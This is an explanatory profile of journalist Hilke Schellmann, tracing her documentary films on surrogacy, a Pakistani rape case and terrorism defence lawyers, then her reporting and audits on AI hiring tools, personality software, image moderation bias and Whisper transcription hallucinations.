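# Hilke Schellmann: from documentary journalist to AI accountability reporter

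## Who is Hilke Schellmann, and how did she become a documentary journalist?

Hilke Schellmann is a German-born investigative reporter and an associate professor of journalism at New York University (NYU). According to her NYU Journalism faculty biography, *Hilke Schellmann*, she writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for The Wall Street Journal and The Guardian, and her book *The Algorithm* investigates the software that employers use to hire, monitor, promote and fire people. Before reporting on AI, she spent more than a decade in documentary film, radio and news video, and one of her films won an Emmy.

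Schellmann now works in AI accountability reporting, which examines how AI systems affect people and whether they work as their makers say. One of the field's main tools is the algorithm audit, a structured test of an automated system based on its inputs and outputs, often without access to its code. Her work on hiring deals mostly with predictive AI, software that scores or ranks people using patterns learned from past data, rather than software that generates text or images.

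### Berlin, New York and back

Schellmann was working towards a master's degree in cultural theory and aesthetics in Germany when a Fulbright grant took her to NYU's Graduate School of Arts and Science, according to UnionDocs' *Hilke Schellmann*. The Pulitzer Center's *Hilke Schellmann* confirms that she holds that master's from Humboldt University in Berlin and a second one, in journalism, from Columbia University in New York. Her biographies do not date the degrees, but her first stay in New York was probably around 2003. UnionDocs, a nonprofit center for documentary art in Brooklyn, lists her as a founding board member from 2003 to 2007, and the International Documentary Association adds that she co-founded it while in graduate school. She studied at Columbia later, before September 2009.

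During that first stay she took lead roles on several film projects, including films Planned Parenthood commissioned about the March for Women's Lives. She also freelanced for *Studio 360*, a nationally syndicated arts and culture magazine from the New York public radio station WNYC. Back in Berlin she joined Story House Productions, a German-American documentary company, and produced 45-minute films for a national German cable channel. Early in her television career she was also a staff producer at *Galileo Mystery*, a German science documentary show, and worked for National Geographic Television and HBO.

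At Columbia, she began investigating commercial surrogacy, in which a woman is paid to carry a baby for other people. She worked with Habiba Nosheen, a Pakistani-born journalist who also has a Columbia journalism degree, and they co-directed the resulting film (UnionDocs, 2009). *Surrogacy: Wombs for Rent?* ran for half an hour on the PBS program *NOW* on September 18, 2009. According to Type Investigations (2009), the film centered on a single mother whom the program's correspondent, Maria Hinojosa, followed through several months of a surrogate pregnancy. When the woman was 14 weeks pregnant, the agency that had brokered the deal vanished, leaving her without health insurance. Surrogacy rules varied from state to state, and the film used her case to show how weak oversight exposed both surrogates and hopeful parents to fraud. It won a South Asian Journalists Association award and the Leslie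 Sander Prize for Social Justice, and was a finalist for the Investigative Reporters and Editors Awards.

### *Outlawed in Pakistan*

Like their previous film, Nosheen and Schellmann's next one centered on one person's case and the system that handled it, but it took years rather than months to make. They went to Pakistan without a story. Nosheen explained in NPR's *Have Women's Rights Evolved In Pakistan?* (2013) that they wanted women who were challenging the system in some way and whom they could follow over a long period. The Human Rights Commission of Pakistan suggested a teenager named Kainat Soomro. At first they followed two other women as well. Schellmann told Khan (2013) in *Why Is It So Hard to Try A Rape Case in Pakistan?*, an interview for the PBS investigative documentary series FRONTLINE, that they narrowed the film to Soomro because so much kept happening in her court case.

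Soomro was 13 in 2007 when, by her account, four men kidnapped, drugged and raped her. Village elders then ordered her death, according to the Amsterdam documentary festival's listing, IDFA's *Outlawed in Pakistan* (2012). Her family refused to kill her and fled to Karachi. A women's organization, War Against Rape, helped find her a lawyer, Faisal Siddiqi. Police arrested the four men, who denied the crime and spent about three years in jail without bail.

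*Outlawed in Pakistan* (Nosheen and Schellmann, 2013) shows that the court had very little evidence. A medical examination established that intercourse had taken place, but nobody tested for sperm or DNA. The investigating officer did not believe Soomro. Schellmann told NPR that he went to one of the places where Soomro said the men had raped her, found the house locked and never came back. In court, the defense lawyer, Waqar Shah, asked Soomro 200 or 300 questions, by his own recollection. He argued that there had been no rape because she had married one of the accused after a love affair, and he had a marriage certificate and photographs to support this. Soomro said she did not remember anyone taking the pictures. Siddiqi said she vaguely recalled signing some documents in a courtroom.

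The filmmakers found the name of the cleric who said he had performed the marriage in the court documents, and traveled to a nearby town to find him. They also established from school and birth records that Soomro had been 13 at the time. Her age mattered because Pakistan's secular law does not let a girl under 16 consent to marriage, while Islamic law allows a girl to marry once she has reached puberty. Pakistani courts tend to follow Islamic law where the two conflict, and the judge did so in this case. He ruled the marriage valid and sided with the men, adding that a father and son, two of the accused, would never commit such a crime together in Pakistan. He concluded that Soomro's accusations were a product of her own fantasy. Her family appealed. Her brother later died, and the family held the four men responsible. The men denied any part in it, and police closed the investigation after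 four months for lack of evidence.

Nosheen and Schellmann do not claim to know what happened to Soomro. In Bustle's *Documentary Film 'Outlawed in Pakistan' Breaks Boundaries*, they said they had disclosed the facts and trusted viewers to reach their own conclusions. They were much firmer that the remedy was DNA testing, which Schellmann told NPR could have resolved the case easily. That seems a little too strong, because a match with the man who said he was Soomro's husband would have left the question of consent open. A match with any of the other three men, though, would have been very hard for the defense to explain.

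For a long time, Schellmann and Nosheen made the film by themselves, with a camera and their savings. They worked unpaid during their vacations, with some journalism grants to cover expenses, and Schellmann joined Nosheen on trips home for family weddings. Later, FRONTLINE and ITVS, an organization that funds independent films for public television, provided money for full translations and more reporting. Nosheen speaks Urdu, but some of the footage was in Sindhi, and the pair had relied on translation on the fly. The full translations turned up important passages in footage they already had, including some that clarified the threats against Soomro. The funding also let them track down the investigating officer, who had moved. They had heard before Sundance that he had done little on the case, but had left this out because they had not spoken to him. The festival cut therefore stayed closer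 to Soomro's point of view, although it included the accused men and their lawyer. The FRONTLINE version went much further into the legal case.

It took time to get access to the accused. The filmmakers had to win over the defense lawyer and then the men themselves, and they made another trip to interview one who had failed to appear. Nosheen recalled that the men wanted to talk because they felt wronged by the denial of bail. She also thought it helped that nobody took two women with a camera very seriously. When Soomro learned of the interviews, she was hurt and asked why they would talk to the other side if they believed her. Nosheen expected to lose her as a subject and was prepared to accept that, because she and Schellmann had decided from the start not to base the film on the family's account alone.

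Documents were also hard to verify. Nosheen told Khan that a reporter in the United States can confirm a marriage with a phone call, but in Pakistan she had to allow for forgery, so a document did not prove that the event had happened. This mattered because a marriage certificate was central to the defense.

Schellmann and Nosheen made the film together. University of Wisconsin Libraries' *Outlawed in Pakistan* credits both women as directors, writers, producers and cinematographers, with Nosheen as narrator and Hemal Trivedi as editor. Some of Schellmann's biographies, including the current one at NYU, say she directed, produced and shot the film but don't mention Nosheen. That is accurate about Schellmann but understates the role of Nosheen, who was the Urdu speaker and went alone to at least one shoot with the defense lawyer.

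IDFA lists its own 2012 screening of the film as the world premiere, so the usual statement that it premiered at Sundance in January 2013 is slightly inaccurate. The festival cut ran 39 minutes. FRONTLINE broadcast a longer version on May 28, 2013. PBS streams that version at just under 53 minutes, while *Outlawed in Pakistan* (2013), the archive record from GBH, the Boston station behind FRONTLINE, lists the broadcast master at 56 minutes and 10 seconds. The 60 minutes listed in some catalogs is presumably the length of the television slot.

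Sources disagree on how long the film took. IDFA gives four years of filming for the short cut. For the broadcast version, FRONTLINE's press release by Taddonio (2013), *Outlawed in Pakistan*, gives "nearly four years," and GBH gives five. Nosheen also said after the Emmys that the film took five years to make. Counting back four years from the broadcast puts the first trip in 2009, but Bustle reports that the pair arrived a few months after the alleged crime in 2007, which fits the higher figure better.

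In April 2014 the film won the Overseas Press Club's David A. Andelman and Pamela Title Award, for international broadcast reporting that shows a concern for the human condition. The award went to Nosheen, Schellmann, Trivedi and Dan Sugarman (Taddonio, *"Outlawed in Pakistan" Wins Overseas Press Club Award*, 2014). On September 30, 2014, the film won a News and Documentary Emmy for Outstanding Research (Pulitzer Center, *"Outlawed in Pakistan" Wins Emmy for Outstanding Research*, 2014). This is a craft category, so the honor is narrower than "Emmy-winning documentary" might suggest. The film was also nominated for long-form informational programming, but HBO's *The Crash Reel* won that award (National Academy of Television Arts & Sciences, *National Academy of Television Arts and Sciences Announces Winners*, 2014). The research award arguably suited the film better, because its makers had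 to find the witnesses and check the papers themselves.

### Newsroom video and *The Devil's Advocate*

For part of this time, Schellmann had a day job as a multimedia reporter for The Wall Street Journal's New York section. She worked there for two years and led the video coverage as what ITVS's *Outlawed in Pakistan* calls a "one woman band." By May 2013 she had left the paper and was teaching at Columbia's Graduate School of Journalism. She became the school's director of video journalism and was also an adjunct professor there, according to *Hilke Schellmann*, a festival biography from Double Exposure. She was director before NYU hired her in 2017.

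Two of Schellmann's projects from her Columbia years were part of much larger productions. *Hilke Schellmann*, her page at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), credits her with a video dated April 16, 2015, about people whom World Bank projects had pushed off their land. The video was part of an 11-month investigation by a team of more than 50 journalists, who estimated that such projects had physically or economically displaced 3.4 million people in a decade. According to ICIJ's *Communities Pushed Aside Around the World*, former officials said the bank's money had enabled mass evictions of the Anuak people in Ethiopia.

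The other was "Student Debt," a segment of the newsmagazine *VICE* that HBO broadcast on June 24, 2016. NYU Journalism describes it as her investigation and says it found that easy money from federal student loans was driving up the cost of American higher education. The on-screen correspondent was Gianna Toboni, according to VICE's announcement before the broadcast. Video Detective, a listings site, names Schellmann among some twenty producers of the whole episode, which also had a segment on fecal transplants. The Peabody Awards jurors chose "Student Debt" as a finalist in the news category, one of 60 finalists from 1,200 entries for work released in 2016, but they credited only the production companies. These credits make it hard to judge how much of the reporting was hers.

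She and Nosheen also directed *The Devil's Advocate* together. They wanted to know what it is like to represent men accused of terrorism, and met dozens of lawyers before choosing three, according to MetFilm Sales' press kit, *The Devil's Advocate* (2021). Stanley Cohen defended Sulaiman Abu Ghayth, Osama bin Laden's son-in-law. Pardiss Kebriaei represented Ghaleb al-Bahani, whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay for 12 years without charge. Tamar Birckhead had been a lawyer for Richard Reid, who tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe. The feature runs 74 minutes. A 60-minute version premiered on television on January 5, 2021, according to ITVS's *The Devil's Advocate*, and more than 50 PBS stations carried the film, according to NYU Journalism's *Prof. Hilke Schellmann's documentary The Devil's Advocate airing on PBS* (2021).

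Much of the working method carried over from the Pakistan film. The filmmakers followed Cohen from the first day of the trial to the guilty verdict, and then through his own prosecution for tax evasion until he went to prison. They filmed Birckhead at dinner while her daughter asked whether she would represent Hitler. The Pakistan film had begun with an accuser, so its directors had to seek out the accused to hear both sides. This film followed the defense, so they interviewed Richard Zabel, a federal prosecutor on the Abu Ghayth case, to include the government's side. Documents were less useful this time, at least on Guantánamo, because the government had classified the evidence.

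They did check one of their main characters. Birckhead had grown fond of Reid and believed that he was sorry in the end for what he had tried to do. Nosheen wrote to Reid in prison to ask whether he was sorry, and he replied that he was not.

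## How did her work move to AI in hiring?

Schellmann became an assistant professor at NYU in August 2017. In announcing the appointment, NYU Journalism (2017) described her as a documentary filmmaker and investigative reporter and did not mention AI. About a year later she was working on a Wall Street Journal video about software that interviews job applicants.

### The Lyft ride

She traces the change to a Lyft ride in late 2017, which she described most fully on *AI + Hiring*, a podcast by the law firm Orrick. After a consumer law conference in Washington, DC, she took a Lyft to the train station. She asked the driver how his day had gone, and he said a robot had interviewed him for a job as a baggage handler at a local airport. The "robot" was a recorded voice on the phone, as she explained in HR Brew's *Talent leaders should approach AI-powered hiring tools with skepticism, warns one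 author* (2024). It asked why he wanted the job and what his strengths and weaknesses were. She made a note and asked the driver whether she could call him again, then mostly forgot about it for a couple of months.

A talk at an AI ethics conference in February 2018 reminded her of it. The speaker had just left a senior post at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. She said she was losing sleep over software that measures how productive workers are. Some of it counted absences, and mothers and people with disabilities tend to be absent most. In April, Schellmann went to her first human resources technology conference, where she watched a demonstration by a company called HireVue, according to Quartz.

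HireVue sells one-way video interviews, in which applicants record answers to preset questions without an interviewer. At the time, its software also analyzed their facial movements and tone of voice to predict how well they would suit the job. The demonstration impressed Schellmann because she had hired people herself and knew it was hard, and the software seemed to have solved the problem, she said in Publishers Weekly's *Getting Hired in the AI Age* (2023). She then asked vendors how the calculation worked and concluded that it had no scientific basis. A smile, for instance, can mean that someone is happy or nervous.

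She told the Orrick podcast that she came to the subject "absolutely by chance." The ride probably does explain why she chose hiring, but she was already writing about AI. On December 5, 2017, within weeks of the ride, she published *The dangerous new technology that will make us question our basic idea of reality* in Quartz, about computer-generated audio and video. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who checked photographs for news organizations, told her that convincing fakes were a few years away and that he expected the forgers to win. She also warned that once people know software can fabricate a recording, they can dismiss a real one. Her undated author page at Quartz describes her as "currently obsessed" with what automation and AI were doing to the news business.

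### AI at The Wall Street Journal

Her first big outlet for this work was *Moving Upstream*, The Wall Street Journal's in-depth video series. She was a showrunner and reporter on the series, according to NYU Journalism. The episode on hiring, "The Robots Are Now Hiring," came out on September 20, 2018. It ran 15 minutes and opened the second season, according to TheTVDB's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

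Jason Bellini presented the episode and is the only person named in its listing, but a later reviewer of her book credits the reporting to both of them. Her role is therefore clearer than in the student debt film for *VICE*. A forum post, *Fortune 500 corporations are using artificial intelligence to interview job candidates*, summarizes the episode. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said the company's software made hiring fairer because it lacked human bias. Another company, DeepSense, inferred applicants' personalities from their LinkedIn and Twitter accounts.

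She then covered other uses of AI for the paper, reporting on deepfakes (videos that AI has fabricated or altered) in October 2018, facial recognition in November and police surveillance in May 2019. In January 2020 she returned to hiring with an article on the future of job interviews, and she hosted, reported and produced an episode on AI and work for the paper's podcast *The Future of Everything*. On the Orrick podcast she linked these subjects by saying that AI needs the closest scrutiny when people use it to make high-stakes decisions, such as those about prison sentences, loans and jobs. She also said that she had felt out of her depth with the mathematics at first, but then found that asking skeptical questions helped her a great deal.

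### HireVue drops facial analysis

Others were looking into HireVue by then. Drew Harwell of The Washington Post reported in October 2019 that more than 100 employers used the system and that it had analyzed more than a million job seekers. Researchers quoted in his article, *HireVue's AI face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (Harwell, 2019), considered it "digital snake oil." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

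On January 12, 2021, HireVue announced that it had stopped analyzing faces. EPIC (2021) noted that the announcement came a year after its complaint. According to HireVue (2021), the company had already removed the visual component from all new assessments in early 2020. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, from SHRM, the professional body for human resources managers, dates the change to March of that year.

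HireVue did not concede that the analysis was unscientific. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told SHRM that smiling did correlate with performance in some customer-facing jobs. But she said people's faces mostly matched what they were saying, so facial analysis added little once the software got better at analyzing language. Parker was franker about the pressure, saying the visual part contributed less and less, until it "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people."

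In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a review of Schellmann's book, the philosopher Evan Selinger (2024) writes that EPIC's complaint and her coverage with Bellini together fueled the bad publicity. That seems about right, though Harwell's article should be counted too, since it appeared only a few months before the change.

HireVue published an audit on the same day as the announcement. The auditor, a firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." But it had examined only the software's use in hiring people early in their careers. The company continued to analyze speech, including pauses and tone, but Selinger writes that it stopped later in 2021. In AB magazine's *How to beat the interview avatar* (2026), HireVue's chief science officer says that scoring now depends only on what the applicant says.

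### Answering in German

The pandemic greatly increased demand for remote interviewing. Fortune (2021) reported that many job seekers never spoke to a person and could not tell whether AI was influencing the decision. In the summer of 2021, Schellmann made a series on AI and hiring for MIT Technology Review, with four episodes of the magazine's podcast *In Machines We Trust* and four articles co-written with Sheridan Wall (NYU Journalism, *In Machines We Trust*). The series was a finalist for a Webby Award.

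The opening article, MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021), showed how software can treat men and women differently without knowing their gender. LinkedIn had withheld name, age, gender and race from its matching algorithms, but they ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. Men did both more readily, so the system referred more men. In 2018 LinkedIn added a second algorithm, which checks that the recommended candidates are representative by gender before recruiters see them. Monster, a rival site, also used behavioral data but did not correct for this. ZipRecruiter's chief executive said his company ignored names and classified people by 64 other types of information, but he would not discuss the details.

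The best-known test of the series is in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, from July 2021. Schellmann and Wall set themselves up as an employer on two products, MyInterview and Curious Thing, and posted a fake job for an office administrator and researcher on both. They selected the traits they wanted in a candidate, including attention to detail on MyInterview and humility, adaptability and resilience on Curious Thing. Schellmann then applied for the job herself.

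Curious Thing's software interviewed Schellmann by phone and scored her English at 8.5 out of 9 when she answered normally. She then took the interview again, answering every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits. She repeated the German interview, and both times the software scored her English at 6 out of 9, even though she had spoken none.

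She also read a German encyclopedia entry to MyInterview, which records video. The software produced a personality profile and rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of all the applicants the reporters had recruited. MyInterview also gives employers a transcript, and hers was a string of English words that made no sense, beginning with "So humidity is desk a beat-up."

Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, explained that the algorithm had taken her personality traits from her voice, not from the content of her answers. That explanation hurts the company's case, because it means an applicant could say anything. Fred Oswald, an organizational psychologist at Rice University, said that intonation is not a fair, reliable or valid basis for hiring. He also said that open-ended answers are a poor way to measure personality, which is why many personality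 tests offer fixed choices. Han Xu, Curious Thing's cofounder, replied that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result "an extremely valuable data point."

Schellmann describes more runs on MyInterview in her book, and Selinger reports the scores:

| What MyInterview heard | Match with the job |
|---|---|
| Her answers for the advertised office job | 83% |
| Her answers as if for a job in journalism | 82% |
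| "I love teamwork," over and over | 71% |
| The Wikipedia entry, read in German | 73% |
| The Wikipedia entry, read in Chinese by a graduate student | 80% |
| An AI voice generator | 79% |

Her two sensible attempts scored highest, so the score may carry a little information. But all six scores fall within 12 points, and an employer who looked only at the number would have had no reason to suspect the attempt in Chinese. The test involved very few people, and real applicants do not recite Wikipedia in the wrong language, so it cannot show how often the software misjudges them. It does show that neither product reliably detected meaningless answers, which is a very basic failure.

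Other journalists were testing these tools too. Bavarian Public Broadcasting had reported in February 2021 that Retorio, a German product, assessed candidates differently when they wore glasses or changed their video background. Retorio's cofounder replied that the software assists human recruiters and is "not an automatic filter." After reading Schellmann's book, Selinger asked MyInterview whether it still inferred personality from candidates' voices. A sales representative eventually told him that it did not, and he suspects Schellmann's reporting was the reason.

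### *The Algorithm*

Schellmann held a Knight Science Journalism fellowship at MIT in 2022, and Hachette published *The Algorithm* in January 2024. She told Knight Science Journalism that she spoke to more than 200 people for the book, including vendors, applicants, lawyers, organizational psychologists and whistleblowers. She also tested products on herself because she had never had to go through this kind of hiring process and wanted to know what applicants faced.

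Some of her reporting covers résumé screeners, software that ranks or rejects job applications before a person sees them. On the Orrick podcast, she explained that an employer usually picks perhaps 50 or 100 successful employees, and the software looks for what their résumés have in common. It then compares each new résumé with that pattern, but it can't distinguish the common features that matter from those that don't. If five of the successful employees are named Jared, the software counts that name in an applicant's favor.

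Vendors rarely show outsiders which features their software uses, so Schellmann went to people who had already seen them. Large employers often test a new tool before adopting it and bring in lawyers and other specialists to vet it. Ken Willner, a former employment lawyer and one of her whistleblowers, found that one screener used the word "Africa" as a variable. It would also have picked up "African American," which Schellmann says would amount to race discrimination. Another evaluator found a screener that favored people named Thomas. In a third case, for a job unrelated to sports, applicants gained points for "baseball" on their résumés and lost points for "softball," which in the United States mostly favors men over women.

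Her sources thought such problems were common. Willner told her he had found problematic variables in about a quarter of the screeners he examined, and that the vendor had never been the one to discover them. John Scott of APTMetrics, a human resources consulting firm, looked at five screeners and found problems in all five. Matthew Scheier, another former employment lawyer, said none of the tools he had reviewed were ready for use. These figures cover only the products that the evaluators' clients happened to bring them, so they are not a survey of the market. Many of the lawyers she interviewed had also signed non-disclosure agreements and could not name the vendors, which makes their accounts hard for others to check. But the people who know most about these products are bound by the same agreements, so it is hard to see how she could have done much better.

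The book also covers software that fails without favoring any group. When Schellmann ran her Twitter and LinkedIn accounts through personality software, it produced opposite profiles. She later returned to personality tests in peer-reviewed audits with academic researchers. On the Orrick podcast, she pointed out that American law does not require a hiring tool to work. An employer could hire only Mets fans, as long as this did not shut out people of a particular race or gender. She therefore asks separately whether each product discriminates, which is the issue with the word "Africa", and whether it picks good employees, which is the issue with the German test.

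Schellmann's reporting pays particular attention to disability. One game was said to measure applicants' processing speed by how fast they could hit the space bar, which puts people with motor impairments at a disadvantage. Employers are supposed to offer alternatives on request, but vocational counselors told Schellmann that they never heard back when they asked for one.

She told HR Brew that she is "totally not against" AI in hiring. She accepts that companies need some kind of technology to handle the volume of applications, which is about three million a year at Google alone, and she does not want them to go back to reading every résumé by hand. She says employers who want to pick at random can use a random number generator for free. She agrees that the hiring tools clearly save money, but she has seen little evidence that they find the best people.

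### Reception, and was she first?

The New York Times named *The Algorithm* one of the five best books on AI and called it "the best available case study" of its subject, according to the bookseller The Nile's page for the book. The Financial Times chose it as one of its best books of 2024, and it won an Anthem Award. Publishers Weekly called it "a striking indictment of AI's flaws and misuses" in a 2023 review.

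Selinger agreed with most of the book and called it a wake-up call, but he passed over the chapters on workplace surveillance and health data as familiar. He thought a proposal Schellmann cites, for the government to test hiring tools before vendors can sell them, was "bold but impractical," because vendors keep updating their software and any approval would soon be out of date. A Goodreads reader who had skimmed some of the later chapters described the evidence as "highly anecdotal." That criticism is partly fair, because the book is strongest at showing that particular products failed and much weaker on how often that happens or whether human recruiters would have done better.

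HireVue's executives had made that last point to SHRM in 2021, before the book came out. Parker said that no company can interview 1,000 people by hand and treat them all alike, but an algorithm can. Later research gives the vendors some support. *Study shows AI agent interviewers improve hiring, retention in customer service jobs*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a study of call-center recruitment in which chatbot interviews led to more hires and fewer early departures. That is the sort of evidence Schellmann said she could not find. But the study covers only one kind of job, and a chatbot that conducts interviews is a different product from software that scores recordings, so the study is weak evidence for the tools she tested.

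Hachette Speakers Bureau, which books her talks, calls her "the first journalist to uncover widespread race, gender, and disability discrimination" in AI hiring and employment tools. That claim is hard to sustain, at least for gender. On October 10, 2018, Reuters published Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Five people familiar with the project told Jeffrey Dastin that Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool penalized résumés containing the word "women's" and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017 and said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

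The *Moving Upstream* episode came out three weeks before Dastin's story, but the available descriptions of it mention questions about fairness and no finding of discrimination. The worry was not new then either, since HireVue (2018) had answered questions about algorithmic bias that July. Schellmann cites the Amazon case in interviews. Dastin wrote about one company's experiment, while she gathered cases from many products, covering race and disability as well as gender. That is an achievement, though it doesn't make her first, and the bureau could perhaps defend its wording on the grounds that it said "widespread."

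## What has she found by testing AI systems with researchers and other newsrooms?

Most of Schellmann's own tests of hiring software relied on a few recordings or documents, often her own. From late 2020 she also worked with academics, who could run similar tests on dozens of people or thousands of recordings. NYU Journalism describes this as a model of public scholarship, in which a reporter's question becomes the basis of an academic study and the reporter then reports the results to the public.

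The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting, made her one of its AI Accountability Fellows in 2022. In July 2023, Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) published "How to report better on artificial intelligence," which she wrote for other reporters with the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor and the journalist Ari Sen. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Grantee Hilke Schellmann Speaks About AI Hiring Tools at Benedictine University* (2024), she told students that many journalists feel outmatched by AI and rely on what the companies tell them. She advised them to try the products themselves, since many come with free trials.

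Her NYU biography also lists Nature Machine Intelligence among the journals that have published her research, but gives no title, date or finding for the paper. The biography describes her peer-reviewed work as audits of personality tests and speech-to-text software, so the paper is presumably about one of these.

### Personality scores from a résumé

Schellmann had tried personality software only on herself, so the opposite results she got could have been a fluke. For *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested two such products, Humantic AI and Crystal, on résumés and social media profiles from 94 people. Alene Rhea of NYU led the team, which included Schellmann, computer and data scientists, a sociologist and an industrial psychologist.

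They chose the two products partly because both accept text that is easy to alter and return numerical scores. Humantic AI listed Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as customers, and Crystal claimed 90% of the Fortune 500, though neither separated hiring from other uses such as sales. Both products score people on the four traits in the DiSC test: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. The DiSC website advises against using the scores to screen job applicants.

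The audit tested whether the scores were stable, not whether they were right. A score is stable if a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. A test must be stable to be valid, but stability doesn't make it useful, since software that scored people by the length of their surnames would also be stable.

The team measured stability with correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores match perfectly across applicants, and 0 means they are unrelated. The team set 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals, following a textbook on psychological measurement. The ranges below run from the least stable trait to the most stable.

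| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Same résumé, scored a month later | Identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

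File format mattered only for Crystal, which often scored the same résumé differently as a PDF and as plain text. The two products' tests weren't quite equivalent, because Humantic AI's compared PDFs with Word documents. Switching from a résumé to a LinkedIn profile changed the scores far more. Some difference is reasonable because the two documents contain different text, and the Humantic AI figures for this comparison come from only 27 people. But both products let employers rank applicants scored from a résumé against applicants scored from LinkedIn, and the scores from the two sources had very little in common.

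The researchers also found that when a résumé contained a LinkedIn address, Humantic AI scored the LinkedIn profile instead of the résumé. It then permanently linked any email address on the résumé to that profile. When the researchers submitted résumés that were blank except for one of these linked addresses, the software returned a full personality profile. In one case, it linked a participant's LinkedIn account to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

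A week into the audit, Humantic AI discovered it and offered to collaborate. The team declined to stay neutral, and so gave up any chance of seeing the model or its data. The paper mentions no response from Crystal. The group and one more author described the general method in *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* (2022), published in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*.

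The participants were 26 on average and none was over 40, so they do not represent all job seekers. The team tested only the personality scores, not the "match scores" that compare an applicant with an employer's ideal candidate, and could not say whether anyone lost a job or whether the software discriminated. But a sample of 94 is large enough to establish instability this severe, and the vendors have little reason to object to the standard, since their own products treat the scores as interchangeable.

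### Photographs of women

For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), Schellmann and Gianluca Mauro, an AI entrepreneur, ran hundreds of photos through image moderation tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Social media companies use such tools to catch violent or pornographic images before anyone sees them. The tools can also rate how sexually suggestive, or "racy," a picture is, and platforms may show racy pictures to fewer people.

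The reporters found that the tools rated women as more suggestive than men in comparable pictures. Microsoft's tool gave a photo of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96%, compared with 14% for a photo of two men in underwear. The tools also rated medical pictures as sexual, including a photo released by the US National Cancer Institute that showed how to examine a breast. Microsoft's tool rated it "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, Amazon's labeled it explicit nudity, and Google's gave it the highest possible score for raciness.

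Mauro then posed for the camera himself, bare-chested in long pants, and scored below 22% with Microsoft's tool. He scored 97% when he put on a bra and 99% when the bra was next to him. This is the neatest of their experiments because the person stays the same. It also complicates the finding a little, since the software was evidently reacting to the bra and not only to women's bodies.

The investigation had begun with a LinkedIn post that Mauro made in May 2021. The post, a text with a picture of two women in tube tops, got 29 views in an hour instead of his usual 1,000 or so. The same text with another picture got 849 views. When the reporters later posted the two underwear photos, the photo of the women got eight views in an hour and the photo of the men got 655.

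Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, replied that the company's initial results did not suggest more false alarms for women than for men. Google said it was still improving its classifiers. Amazon said its tool only labels images for human moderators to evaluate. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, said it combines automated techniques with human review and reports from members.

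The tests support the claim about the ratings better than the claim about their effects. The article gives striking examples but not the overall error rates for men and women needed to refute Crampton. Two pairs of LinkedIn posts cannot establish how the platform ranks pictures, and the article does not prove that LinkedIn used the Microsoft tool. The reporters mostly wrote that the results "suggested" suppression, but they went beyond their evidence when they stated as fact that companies using these or similar algorithms had suppressed countless images of women.

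### Whisper

Schellmann's best-known joint project concerns Whisper, the speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in September 2022. Whisper's transcripts are usually very accurate, but it sometimes hallucinates, meaning that it invents words nobody spoke.

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi, Schellmann and two co-authors tried to measure how often this happens. They took 13,140 clips, averaging ten seconds, from recorded interviews with 437 people. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others served as a control group.

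Schellmann and her co-authors ran the clips through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. They had noticed that invented passages usually changed between runs while the correct parts stayed the same, so they searched for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They then checked those clips by hand. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about sticks dipped in egg wash.

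Whisper invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4% of the total. The authors judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. Some described violence or sexual contact. Others contained invented names, relationships or illnesses, or referred the reader to a website. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both transcriptions.

The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses seem to be part of the reason. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group, and clips with more silence were more likely to produce invented text.

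The paper also reports that OpenAI's system improved. When the researchers reran the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations, and a random sample of 250 clips produced only one new case. They attributed the improvement to an update that November.

They ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable made-up text, and concluded that hallucination was then a problem specific to OpenAI. That conclusion seems too strong, because they had picked those clips for Whisper's failures on them. The test would have missed any hallucinations a rival service produced only on other clips.

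### The Associated Press story

*Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) brought the subject to a much larger audience that October. Schellmann and Garance Burke, a reporter at the Associated Press (AP), interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers, some of whom described far higher rates of hallucination than those in the earlier paper. A University of Michigan researcher found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected. One developer found them in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts.

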